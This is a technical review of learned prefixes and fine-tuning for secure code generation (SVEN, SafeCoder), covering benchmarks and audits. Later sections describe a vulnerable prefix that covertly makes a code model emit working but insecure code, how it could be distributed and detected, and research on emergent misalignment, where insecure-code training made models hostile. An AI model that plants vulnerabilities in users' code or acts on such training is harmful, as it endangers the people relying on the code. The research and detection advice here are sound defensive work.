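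Newer models leave less room for improvement on some of these tasks. In *From Model to Breach*, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 15 later open-weight code models on 17 of the Copilot study's Python scenarios. Depending on the model, 10% to 37% of the valid programs were vulnerable. They also rewrote the scenarios as plain instructions for seven of the models and scored each scenario by how severe the weakness is and how often it appears. SQL injection had almost disappeared, but one path traversal scenario scored about 7 out of 10 for all seven models. A secure prefix for such models would help little with SQL injection, which accounts for a quarter of SVEN's training functions, but could still help against path traversal.

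### The effect of temperature

The secure prefix worked better at lower temperatures. At 0.1, it reached a 100% security rate in every scenario except two, converting decimal numbers to text and filling a data structure. The original model's overall rate hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.8, but its rates in individual scenarios did, and at 0.1 they tended to be either 100% or 0%.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a single token decides whether a program is secure, and the secure option has a probability of 60% in one scenario and 40% in another. At a temperature of 0.4, these probabilities become 73% and 27%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. The average stays at 50%. If a prefix makes the secure option more likely than the insecure one in both scenarios, lowering the temperature moves both probabilities toward 100%. Lowering the temperature can therefore add some security when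 the secure prefix is used, though the code will be less varied.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite. A higher temperature raised the share of secure programs from 80.9% to 87.7% when they used a soft prompt with the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen2. They suggest that more random sampling gives the model a chance to use secure patterns that were rare in its training data. The two findings are compatible if the secure completion was still less likely than the vulnerable one in many of the scenarios that their soft prompt had not fixed. More randomness may also have produced more broken code, in which a static analyser may find nothing wrong.

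### The cost in working code

He and Vechev measured the ability to write working code separately, on HumanEval. The relative change in this table compares pass@1 with the secure prefix to pass@1 without it:

| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, secure prefix | Relative change | pass@100, original | pass@100, secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7 | 6.0 | −10% | 18.6 | 19.3 |
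| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6 | 16.9 | −9% | 52.2 | 50.9 |
| InCoder | 15.7 | 16.8 | +7% | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| SantaCoder | 13.8 | 13.2 | −4% | 38.5 | 37.3 |

They conclude that scores with the prefixes closely match the original ones, and that the slight reductions in some cases are acceptable in practice. This is fair in absolute terms, since the largest loss is 2.3 percentage points, or about four of the benchmark's 164 problems. But CodeGen-2.7B, the model with the best security result, solved few problems to begin with and lost about one in six of its working first attempts.

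The loss mostly disappears at pass@100, but that measure is not very sensitive to it. If the chance of solving a problem falls from 10% to 8% per attempt, the model will still almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. Pass@1 is the more relevant figure because a programmer who accepts the first suggestion would notice the difference.

The HumanEval scores have other limits. For each k, He and Vechev ran the models at four temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 and reported the best score, so a model's pass@1 and its security rate may come from different temperatures. More than half of SVEN's training functions are in C or C++, but HumanEval contains only Python problems, so it doesn't measure whether the prefix made the models worse at writing C.

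### Rewording the prompt

Pearce and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt affected how often Copilot wrote secure code. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev repeated their experiment with CodeGen-2.7B, using one SQL injection scenario and 16 slightly altered versions of the prompt. The original model's security rate varied from version to version, as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, the rate was 100% on every version. They think the signal from the prefix was stronger than the effect of the changes.

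This was close to a best case for the method. SQL injection has more training examples than any other weakness, and the prefix had reached 100% on the original scenario. If the prefix had made the secure completion overwhelmingly likely, a change in wording could reduce that probability considerably without producing many insecure programs. In a scenario where the prefix reaches only 80%, the same change could have a visible effect.

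*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) did find such effects when it later tested He and Vechev's released prefixes on reworded versions of the security prompts. On the unchanged prompts, the same CodeGen model with the secure prefix had a security rate of 93.7%, which independently confirms the original result. Rewording lowered the rate by about 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of change. In the worst case, the share of insecure programs roughly tripled, from 6% to 19%.

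Tessa and colleagues conclude that the prefix has learned associations between prompt patterns and secure code, not the principles that make code secure. This is plausible because the prefix and the prompt both act on the model through attention, and nothing in the training losses prevents the prompt from having the stronger effect. But the audit does not prove it, because a programmer who knew the principles could also write less secure code when asked for something different.

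The smallest drops may be due to chance, since the audit used a single run with a fixed random seed. Judging by He and Vechev's counts for each scenario, the random error of one run is a little over one percentage point, so a drop of 2 points is hard to distinguish from noise. A drop of 13 points is well outside that error, but the resulting rate of about 81% is still well above the 59% that the original model scored on the unchanged prompts. The audit measures each drop against the prefix's own score, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over the original model would remain if both received the reworded prompts.

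### Weaknesses outside the training set

He and Vechev also tested CodeGen-2.7B on weaknesses that have no examples in the training set. In 12 scenarios covering four weaknesses from the Copilot study, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 53.4% to 77.1%. In 17 scenarios covering 13 other weaknesses, from a separate collection of Python prompts, it raised the rate only from 49.1% to 57.3%.

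The better result comes partly from weaknesses that resemble those in the training set. One of the four is buffer overflow (CWE-119), the general category that includes out-of-bounds reads and writes. The prefix helped significantly in one of the three CWE-119 scenarios, where the model has to look up an element in a fixed-size array, which is almost the same task as in the out-of-bounds read scenarios.

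Another of the four is deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have written. In all three of its scenarios, the model has to load YAML data, and the secure prefix made the model more likely to use `yaml.safe_load`, the function missing from the prefix's training set. This is real generalisation, but a single learned preference affects three of the 12 scenarios. The prefix also helped in two of the three scenarios on hard-coded passwords.

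In one scenario, where the task was to save a file that only certain users may access (CWE-732), the prefix lowered the security rate by about 20 percentage points. This is an exception to He and Vechev's claim that the prefix does not reduce security on the weaknesses to which it fails to generalise.

Among the 17 scenarios in the separate collection, the prefix brought a clear improvement in five:

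- hashing a password
- removing a tag from a web page
- requesting a web address that depends on outside data
- storing a password in a cookie
- reading an XML file

The other 12 scenarios hardly changed. If they contributed nothing to the average, the five improved by about 28 percentage points each. That is a substantial effect, but a user could not easily have predicted which scenarios would benefit.

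The prefix did not always generalise to weaknesses similar to those it was trained on. XPath injection (CWE-643) closely resembles SQL injection, since in both cases a program pastes a user's text into a query, but the prefix barely changed the security rate for XPath injection. Secure XPath queries use different library calls from secure database commands, and He and Vechev think that the prefix fails to generalise where the training data contain no relevant behaviour. They suggest a broader training set that includes languages other than Python, C and C++.

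## Does the code still work when security and function are tested together?

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev used one set of prompts to test whether code was secure and another to test whether it worked. When later researchers tested each program for both, most of the secure prefix's advantage disappeared. In the clearest comparison, the prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate by 18 percentage points, but the share of attempts that both worked and were secure rose by only 3 points.

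### Programs that are secure because they do nothing

*RESCUE* (2025), a paper on a later method, notes that code which does nothing is always secure. One test prompt, for example, asks for a web handler that runs the system's ping command on an address supplied by a visitor. The risk is that the visitor adds a second command to the address. With the secure prefix, CodeGen once completed this prompt with only comments describing the command's arguments. The file parses, runs no command and contains no vulnerability, so it raises the security rate. The rate counts identical programs only once, so this file has as much weight as a vulnerable program that CodeGen generated many times.

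A separate test on HumanEval doesn't show whether a model avoids vulnerabilities by writing code that doesn't work. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (also published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*), point out that such exercises are too simple to give a model much chance to write a vulnerability. A model with a learned prefix could therefore do well on both HumanEval and a security test by writing good code for harmless problems and empty functions for risky ones.

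### Two joint measures

Secure-pass@k has the same formula as pass@k, except that r counts only the programs that pass both the unit tests and the security checks. For k = 1, it is the share of attempts that pass both. A related measure, the security rate among correct programs, takes only the programs that pass the unit tests and gives the share that are secure.

Suppose a model answers the ping prompt ten times:

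| Completion | Number | Parses | Passes unit tests | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working program with the flaw | 6 identical copies | yes | yes | no |
| Working program without the flaw | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Comments only | 2 different versions | yes | no | yes |
| Program with a syntax error | 1 | no | no | not checked |

Removing the duplicates and the syntax error leaves four programs, three of which are secure, so the security rate is 75%. Seven of the ten completions work, so pass@1 is 70%. Only one of those seven is secure, so the security rate among correct programs is 14%, and secure-pass@1 is 10%. Five completions drawn at random from the ten have a 50% chance of including the one that is both correct and secure.

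Dai and colleagues consider secure-pass@1 too strict, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. Their alternative, SAFE, gives secure programs partial credit. A secure program that passes a share c of its tests scores (eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), which is 1 for passing them all and 0.38 for passing half.

Scoring code for security and function together has spread slowly. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) still describes it as largely overlooked in earlier work. That paper scores both on the same tasks, but for one benchmark it uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the code works.

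### CodeGen with and without the prefix

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, by Yanjun Fu and colleagues, introduces the benchmark CodeGuard+ and proposes an alternative to prefixes. The benchmark has 91 prompts covering 34 weaknesses in Python, C and C++. Fu and colleagues adapted 31 of them from the Copilot study and 60 from SecurityEval, a collection of Python prompts.

The prompts were rewritten so that the generated programs could be tested. For example, the prompt about copying input to a buffer now also requires the program to print the buffer, so that a test can compare the output with the input. Database prompts use SQLite, which stores its data in an ordinary file, instead of MySQL, which needs a server. The unit tests check only function, so a vulnerable program can pass them. A program counts as secure if neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, Sonar, finds a vulnerability.

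Fu and colleagues tested CodeGen-2.7B with and without He and Vechev's released secure prefix. They sampled ten completions per prompt at a temperature of 0.4 and repeated this with ten random seeds:

| Measure | Original model | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| Pass@1 | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| Security rate among correct programs | 40.86% | 51.80% |
| Secure-pass@1 | 26.07% | 29.14% |

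The prefix's security rate was well below the 92% in He and Vechev's test, partly because 58 of the 91 prompts cover weaknesses outside its training set, and partly because a program now has to pass two analysers. The gain of 3.07 points in secure-pass@1 is probably real for these prompts, since each score has a random error of about 0.8 points.

The security rate among correct programs is harder to interpret than it looks. Fu and colleagues average it over prompts and enter a zero for any prompt on which no completion works, so a lack of function lowers this score too. The other two joint figures allow a simpler breakdown of every 100 attempts:

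| Outcome | Original model | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| Works but is insecure | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| Fails the unit tests | 50.1 | 57.1 |

With the prefix, the number of working but insecure programs fell by ten per 100 attempts, a 42% reduction. The number of working, secure programs rose by three, and the number of failures rose by seven.

The prefix may help more than the small gain in secure-pass@1 suggests. A programmer usually notices when code doesn't work, but a vulnerability can stay in a product for years. Among the programs that passed the unit tests, 48% were insecure without the prefix and 32% with it. Secure-pass@1 doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts both broken programs and working but vulnerable ones as failures. However, the prefix also leaves the programmer with fewer usable suggestions.

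CodeGen lost 14% of its working programs on this benchmark and 16% on HumanEval, so HumanEval had given a fair estimate of the loss of functionality. The security rate was misleading because it counted secure programs that didn't work as successes for the prefix.

### Where the ranking reversed

In CodeGuard+, 33 prompts cover the nine weaknesses in the prefix's training set. On 11 of these prompts, including one for greeting a visitor by name, the model with the prefix had a security rate at least as high as the original model's but a lower secure-pass@1. Secure-pass@1 fell by as little as 1 point, for looking up an array element, and as much as 74 points, for unsubscribing an email address.

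The unsubscribe task comes from He and Vechev's own test, where the prefix had a perfect security rate. On the revised prompt, the original model must have written working, secure code in at least 74% of its attempts, or its score could not have fallen by 74 points. With the prefix, the model was more likely to write an incomplete database query. One completion looks for the address with this line and then stops:

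```python
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

Passing the address separately from the query is the right defence against SQL injection. But the query doesn't name a table, and the program never deletes the address.

The diff masks are one possible cause. A typical fix for SQL injection replaces the user's text in the query with a placeholder and passes the text as a separate argument. The character mask marks the placeholder and the argument but not the rest of the query, so the security losses train the prefix to make a placeholder likely. A prefix that does this too early will cut the query short. The KL penalty should discourage this, but it only limits the change in probability. The switch to SQLite may also have contributed, because its placeholder is a question mark, while the MySQL library in the original prompt uses %s. Fu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

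The prefix still scored 3 points higher on average across the whole benchmark, so its gains on other prompts must have outweighed these reversals.

### The 2026 audit

Tessa and colleagues report a much worse result. Besides rewording He and Vechev's prompts, they tested the prefix on 67 Python completion tasks from a benchmark called CodeSecEval, with ten attempts per task. Its unit tests check security as well as function. These are the results as shares of the 670 expected programs:

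| Check | Secure | Insecure or failing | Does not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66.3% | 13.1% | not checked |
| GPT-4o as judge | 7.0% | 72.2% | not checked |
| Unit tests | 5.8% | 27.6% | 46.0% |

CodeQL passed more than eleven times as many programs as the unit tests did. About a fifth of the expected programs are missing from the table because the model produced no output for them. About half or more of the programs that CodeQL passed must have been non-functional, since the groups of CodeQL-passing and non-functional programs are too large to overlap less.

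Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter consensus figure, for which a program must pass CodeQL, a second analyser called Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. They report 7.0%, which is impossible if only 5.8% passed the unit tests. The figures for the other two methods in the audit have the same problem. SVEN's consensus figure equals the share that GPT-4o approved, so the consensus apparently did not apply the unit tests as described. The audit's logs record some programs that crashed during testing as "unknown", and the consensus may not have counted these as failures.

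When the auditors reversed the security advice in the prompts, for example from validating inputs to disabling validation, the consensus rose from 7.0% to 9.3%, while the share passing the unit tests fell from 5.8% to 1.3%. GPT-4o's verdicts are also a doubtful substitute for tests. When Dai and colleagues checked a sample of programs by hand, they found that one of two other language models had wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 secure programs and the other had flagged all 21. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable ones.

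The unit-test figure is more trustworthy, but a working, secure program can still fail these tests. *Is Your AI-Generated Code Really Secure?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CodeSecEval, gives an example. The prompt describes a function that loads a YAML file and returns its contents. The test also includes a file with the wrong extension and accepts only the exact reply "Error: Invalid file format", which isn't in the prompt, so a function that rejects the file with a different message fails.

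One of the audit's own case studies has a similar flaw. The prompt requires the program to load a login token with pickle, Python's unsafe object loader, but the test supplies a JSON token, so a program that follows the prompt can't pass.

The audit also can't show whether the prefix caused these failures, because Tessa and colleagues give scores for unmodified CodeGen on HumanEval but did not run it in the joint test. Wang, Luo and colleagues did test an unmodified CodeGen model on the same 67 tasks. That model, which had about 6 billion parameters and additional training on Python, passed 2.09% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 5.8% for the model with the prefix. The model versions differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the prefix helped, but it gives no reason to think that the prefix caused most of the failures.

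Much stronger models also do badly on these tasks. GPT-4 scored 13.43%, and 34.48% when the prompts spelled out the required checks. Wang, Luo and colleagues later expanded the benchmark, and GPT-5 passed only 3.48% of the new edition's completion tasks but 37.86% of the tasks written as plain descriptions. A score of 5.8% on the completion tasks is therefore weak evidence about the prefix's effect.

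### The prefix or the model?

Even without the prefix, CodeGen-2.7B failed half of its attempts on CodeGuard+. Fu and colleagues also tested StarCoder2-3B, a newer model of similar size, without security training. Its security rate was 55.43%, below the 71.91% of CodeGen with the prefix, but its secure-pass@1 was almost 10 points higher, at 38.88%, because 70.80% of its programs worked. About 55% of those working programs were secure, compared with 52% for the original CodeGen.

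GPT-4 reached a secure-pass@1 of 47.45%, and 68% of its working programs were secure. CodeGen with the prefix solved far fewer problems, but the same share of its working programs were secure. The two models solved different mixes of prompts, and CodeGen may have solved mainly the easier ones. Still, the prefix appears to have improved security among CodeGen's working programs, while the underlying model's weakness kept secure-pass@1 low.

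Changing the sampling method helped CodeGen more than the prefix did. Beam sampling develops 25 partial programs in parallel and favours the more probable ones. It raised the original model's secure-pass@1 from 26.07% to 33.77%, mainly by producing more working code. Adding the prefix raised it by about another 2.5 points, to 36.30%.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect a stronger model to keep more of its ability to write working code when a prefix steers it. Dai and colleagues applied SVEN to five other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench. SVEN lowered both secure-pass@1 and SAFE, so the strictness of secure-pass@1 does not explain the loss. With SVEN, the models wrote secure code that didn't work for many of the tasks they had originally solved with working, secure code, from 34% of them for Qwen2.5-Coder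 to 72% for Mistral.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite initially wrote working but insecure programs for 146 tasks. With SVEN, 69 of these became secure but stopped working. In 52 of the 69, the model had left out the vulnerable code. Another six contained junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

It is unclear whether these results came from prefixes. If they did, they would be strong evidence against the method. Dai and colleagues classify SVEN as a method that updates the model's weights, whereas He and Vechev's prefixes leave the weights frozen. He and Vechev released prefixes only for CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder, so the five models needed new training, and a poorly chosen KL weight could have caused some of the damage. The results show that SVEN's training can seriously harm a capable model, but not whether a well-tuned prefix on a frozen model would do the same.

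## What is the vulnerable prefix for, and what risk does it carry?

During training, the vulnerable prefix supplies the opposing probabilities that the contrastive loss needs. Afterwards, researchers can load it to test how insecure a model's code can become while still working. An attacker could also load it to make the model write working but insecure code.

The vulnerable prefix gives the secure prefix more to learn from. Vulnerable programs affect the secure prefix only through the contrastive loss, so without that loss about half of the 1,440 training functions would have no effect on the secure prefix.

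He and Vechev call the second use adversarial testing. It measures how much less secure an attacker could make a model's code, whereas an ordinary security test measures how often the model writes flawed code without interference. They present this as a way for developers to find a model's weak points and prepare defences.

### How far security fell

With the vulnerable prefix, CodeGen-2.7B's security rate fell from 59.1% to 36.8%. The fall was 23.5 percentage points for the 350M model and 25.3 points for the 6.1B model, so size made little difference. The type of weakness mattered much more. These are the rates for CodeGen-2.7B, calculated from the average program counts, with two scenarios for each weakness:

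| Weakness | Original model | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 66%, 97% | 2%, 0% |
| OS command injection | 22%, 8% | 1%, 8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 28%, 13% | 0%, 0% |
| Path traversal | 91%, 65% | 28%, 12% |
| Null pointer dereference | 0%, 29% | 0%, 4% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 79%, 83% | 62%, 55% |
| Use after free | 100%, 91% | 100%, 80% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 34%, 100% | 38%, 100% |
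| Integer overflow | 100%, 58% | 100%, 73% |

With the vulnerable prefix, the average share of secure programs fell from 49% to 6% across the eight Python scenarios, but only from 67% to 61% across the ten C scenarios. When the task was to store a user's message in a database, 97% of the original model's programs were secure, but none of those generated with the prefix were. In one integer overflow scenario, the prefix raised the share of secure programs from 58% to 73%. Each rate comes from more than 200 programs, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

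He and Vechev report this pattern without explaining it. A prefix works mostly by making code patterns the model has already learned more likely, so one possible reason is that the model has learned some flaws much better than others. Public code often pastes a user's text into a database command. Programmers rarely write code that uses memory after releasing it, so the model may not have learned a common insecure pattern for the prefix to promote in that case.

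This doesn't explain the scenario about converting decimal numbers to text. The original model already wrote insecure code there two-thirds of the time, and the prefix didn't raise that share. The flaw depends on whether a buffer is large enough for a particular format, which may be hard to control with vectors that are the same for every prompt. The length limit on training sequences may matter too, but the number of examples doesn't explain this result any better than it explained the secure prefix's results. Nobody has tested any of these explanations.

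For SQL injection, the prefix also overrode the wording of the prompt. He and Vechev tested it on the same reworded prompts they used for the secure prefix, and the security rate never exceeded 1.6%. One of these prompts contained an instruction to remove the address "in a secure manner", and another contained a function that ran a database command safely. CodeGen was not trained to follow instructions, so a newer model might respond more strongly to a request for secure code.

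The vulnerable prefix had less effect on weaknesses outside the training set. The security rate fell from 53.4% to 44.7% on the 12 scenarios from the Copilot study and from 49.1% to 44.8% on the 17 from the separate Python collection. The prefix was clearly effective in only three of the Copilot scenarios, one involving an array lookup and two involving loading YAML data.

### Does the insecure code still work?

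The vulnerable prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 on HumanEval from 14.0 to 12.5, a difference of two or three problems out of 164. The score fell from 18.6 to 17.6 for the 6.1B model and rose from 6.7 to 6.8 for the 350M model. SantaCoder's pass@1 also rose slightly, but its pass@100 fell from 38.5 to 34.2.

For all three CodeGen models, the vulnerable prefix reduced pass@1 less than the secure prefix did, possibly because insecure code is often shorter and closer to what the model writes without a prefix. For example, the original model often puts a visitor's name into a greeting page without escaping it. The model with the vulnerable prefix does the same, and the page still looks right for any ordinary name.

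These scores don't measure how many programs both work and are vulnerable, which is the number that matters to an attacker. The joint test on CodeGuard+ doesn't measure this either, because it used only the secure prefix.

### How someone could misuse it

He and Vechev acknowledge two forms of misuse. Someone could add the vulnerable prefix to an openly available model and share the result on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Someone could also run a code completion service or editor plugin that uses the prefix without telling customers. Both attacks rely on the code working well enough that nobody looks for a problem.

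For either attack, the attacker needs the model's weights to train a prefix, and control of the copy that the victim uses. Someone who can only send prompts to somebody else's hosted model can't carry out either attack, but a company that runs its own service could, so its customers have to trust it.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the prefix, since a loss of two or three HumanEval problems is easy to overlook. A vulnerability in the output isn't proof either, because about 41% of the original model's programs in He and Vechev's test were insecure. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those of a trusted copy is much more informative. Given the same prompt and settings, an unaltered model matches the publisher's version apart from rounding, and a prefix changes the probabilities. Checking the weight files alone is not enough because the method leaves the weights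 unchanged, so the check has to cover everything that loads with the model.

Customers of a closed service can't make this comparison, but they can test its output. On the prompt about storing a message, a few completions would be enough to distinguish a model that writes secure code 97% of the time from one that never does. Customers can also scan all generated code before using it. CodeQL, which anyone can run, found every flaw used to calculate the 36.8% figure, though it may have missed others.

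### Comparison with data poisoning

Attackers can also tamper with a model's training. He and Vechev compare SVEN with a 2021 study by Roei Schuster and colleagues, who poisoned code completion models by adding bad examples to the training data or by fine-tuning the models. Schuster's team targeted individual cryptographic settings in smaller models, including GPT-2, and did not report whether the models could still write working code. SVEN covers nine weaknesses and works on an already trained model. He and Vechev also point out that SVEN can make a model more secure, which poisoning can't.

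For a defender, a vulnerable prefix differs from poisoned training data mainly in where the attack enters. Poisoned data can reach a model through an honest developer who trains on public code, so even the official copy may be affected. A vulnerable prefix has to come from whoever supplies or runs the model, so getting the model from its original publisher avoids it. A prefix is also easier to undo because removing it restores the original model exactly, whereas the effects of poisoning are spread through the weights.

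### Could training on insecure code affect more than code?

Training a model on insecure code can also make it behave badly outside programming. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this 2025 finding in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The effect, which they call emergent misalignment, did not appear to a similar degree when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code.

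The effect varies by model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all four large models it tested, including Qwen3.5-397B, had lower alignment scores after insecure-code training.

A KL penalty can reduce the problem, but it can also interfere with the intended training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of insecure code with and without the penalty. It reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 4.01% to 0.38%, but it also halved the insecure behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. In a separate test, it stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. They also cite evidence that a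 little further training without the penalty can bring the misbehaviour back.

SVEN's penalty might work differently from the one Kaczér and colleagues used. They applied theirs to the same data that taught the insecure behaviour, whereas SVEN's exempts the changed tokens and so interferes less with learning the flaw. But all of SVEN's training text is code, so its penalty never directly constrains how the model answers ordinary questions.

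Nobody appears to have tested whether a vulnerable prefix on a frozen model causes broad misbehaviour. The closest experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations as it runs. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained such vectors to make a frozen code model write harmful code, and the model's answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful. He saw no sign of this with less obviously malicious code, although he did not test that systematically. The vulnerabilities in SVEN's training data are mostly accidental mistakes, such as a missing check, so they may be more like the less obviously malicious code.

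In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and measured the average change in its activations. They then added that change to the original model's activations, without changing its weights. On 313 forbidden requests, the share of coherent, harmful responses rose from 0% to 23%, slightly more than in the fine-tuned model. This test measures something narrower than the original finding by Betley and colleagues, because the requests were themselves harmful. The models Betley and colleagues trained generally still refused such requests and misbehaved on harmless ones.

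There is also reason to think that a prefix could have this effect in principle. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful examples in a prompt can cause broad misbehaviour with no change to the weights, and a sufficiently long prefix can reproduce the effect of any prompt. Whether a short prefix trained only on code would cause broad misbehaviour is an open question. CodeGen would be awkward to test because it continues text instead of answering questions, though Betley and colleagues avoided this problem with another such model by placing their questions inside a web program.

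A good test would load the vulnerable prefix into a current chat model and ask both ordinary questions and questions that look like programming tasks, because ordinary questions alone can miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then on harmless data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it still gave some when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

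## Do masked losses still help when the model's own weights are trained?

The available experiments suggest that masks still help when a model's own weights are trained. They might have been unnecessary there, because training the weights offers far more capacity than training a prefix, and the model could perhaps learn about security from whole programs. In SafeCoder, the closest successor to SVEN, removing the masks more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Later methods apply the same idea to preference training and reinforcement learning, but their experiments are less conclusive about the effect of the masks themselves.

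### SafeCoder's losses

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* introduced SafeCoder in 2024. SafeCoder adds security training to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model that only continues text learns to follow requests. Each security example contains a request and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one vulnerable. For example, one request asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program uses a 2048-bit key, and the vulnerable one uses a 1024-bit key, which is too short. SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token with Python's difflib library and marks only the tokens that differ, here the two key lengths.

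On the secure program, SafeCoder uses a masked likelihood loss like SVEN's. On the vulnerable program, it uses a masked unlikelihood loss:

L_vul = − Σₜ mₜ × log(1 − P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, i))

Here i is the request and mₜ is the mask value of token xₜ. Suppose "1024" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is only 0.01, so training has little further effect on the token once its probability is low.

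SVEN's contrastive loss compares a token's probabilities under two prefixes. SafeCoder trains a single set of weights, so it would need a second, deliberately insecure model to make the same comparison. It instead uses an unlikelihood loss, which requires only the model's own probability. This loss makes an unwanted token such as "1024" less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it, so the model could choose "512", an even weaker key size. The likelihood loss makes "2048" more likely at the same position.

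SafeCoder doesn't use SVEN's mixed strategy for masks. So when a fix only adds code, as in the markupsafe.escape example, the unlikelihood loss has almost nothing to penalise, and the model has to learn from the secure program alone.

In place of a KL penalty, SafeCoder mixes the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary ones, either 33,000 programming exercises or 18,000 general conversations. Each training step draws one example at random from the combined set. An ordinary example gets the usual next-token loss on its whole answer, and a security example gets the two masked losses. The unchanged tokens in the security programs get no loss.

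Across six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, security rates were 59–70% after ordinary instruction tuning and 89–93% with SafeCoder. Pass@1 on HumanEval was 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower with SafeCoder for all six models, so the paper's description of the improvement as "security-for-free" is a slight exaggeration.

### Removing the masks

SafeCoder's developers removed one part of the method at a time and retrained two of the models. They measured security on 60 scenarios, with 100 programs for each:

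| Version | StarCoder-1B security rate | StarCoder-1B pass@1 | Phi-2 security rate | Phi-2 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| No masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| No unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |

Without the masks, the share of insecure programs rose from 7.9% to 20.1% for StarCoder-1B and from 9.1% to 19.7% for Phi-2. Pass@1 also rose slightly, so the masks helped with security but not with writing working code.

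SafeCoder's comparison isolates the effect of masking better than He and Vechev's, because its ordinary examples stay the same with or without masks. In He and Vechev's comparison, marking every token also removed the KL penalty.

The test still doesn't isolate the benefit of focusing on the right tokens, because removing the masks also makes the two losses conflict on the code before the first edit, much as program masks do in SVEN. For a token with probability p in this shared code, the losses add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pulls even an obvious token, such as the colon at the end of a function's first line, toward a probability of 50%. Some of the lost security may come from this conflict. Using masks only on the vulnerable programs would have avoided most of it, but the paper doesn't include that version.

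### Ordinary data instead of a KL penalty

The paper also compares SafeCoder with SVEN's objective on the same security data. To test SVEN's objective, SafeCoder's developers took models that had already gone through ordinary instruction tuning and trained them on the security examples, with a likelihood loss on changed tokens and a KL penalty on unchanged ones. They tried eight KL weights, doubling from 0.2 to 25.6.

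The result was a trade-off like the one He and Vechev found in their own weight sweep. Settings with better security generally had a lower pass@1, and no weight was best on both. SafeCoder did well on both measures with StarCoder-1B and Phi-2.

This version of SVEN updated all the model's weights instead of training prefixes, and it used the unlikelihood loss in place of the contrastive one. The comparison therefore tests SVEN's way of preserving ordinary behaviour, and its results may not apply to a prefix on a frozen model.

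The comparison also changes both the data and the timing. SafeCoder trains on security and ordinary tasks together, while the SVEN version adds security training afterwards. A third version that included ordinary examples in that later stage would have separated the two effects. The data plausibly matter more. The KL penalty constrains the model only on about 1,100 pairs of security programs, and good behaviour there has to carry over to everything else, whereas SafeCoder trains directly on thousands of ordinary tasks.

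However, the KL penalty has the practical advantage of needing no ordinary training data. The SafeCoder paper says its method doesn't cover completion models like CodeGen, or models that have already finished instruction tuning. Someone who wants to patch such a model may still need a penalty of this kind. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept one in their 2026 method.

### Later tests of SafeCoder

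SafeCoder's original tests measured security and function on separate prompts. Two later papers tested both on the same programs, with conflicting results.

In their work on task vectors, Wang and colleagues tested SafeCoder on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios that cover the same nine weaknesses as SVEN's training set. SafeCoder raised secure-pass@1 for all six models, by 3.3 to 15.3 percentage points. Pass@1 fell for five of the six, by 2.8 to 7.4 points, but the gain in security outweighed this loss of function.

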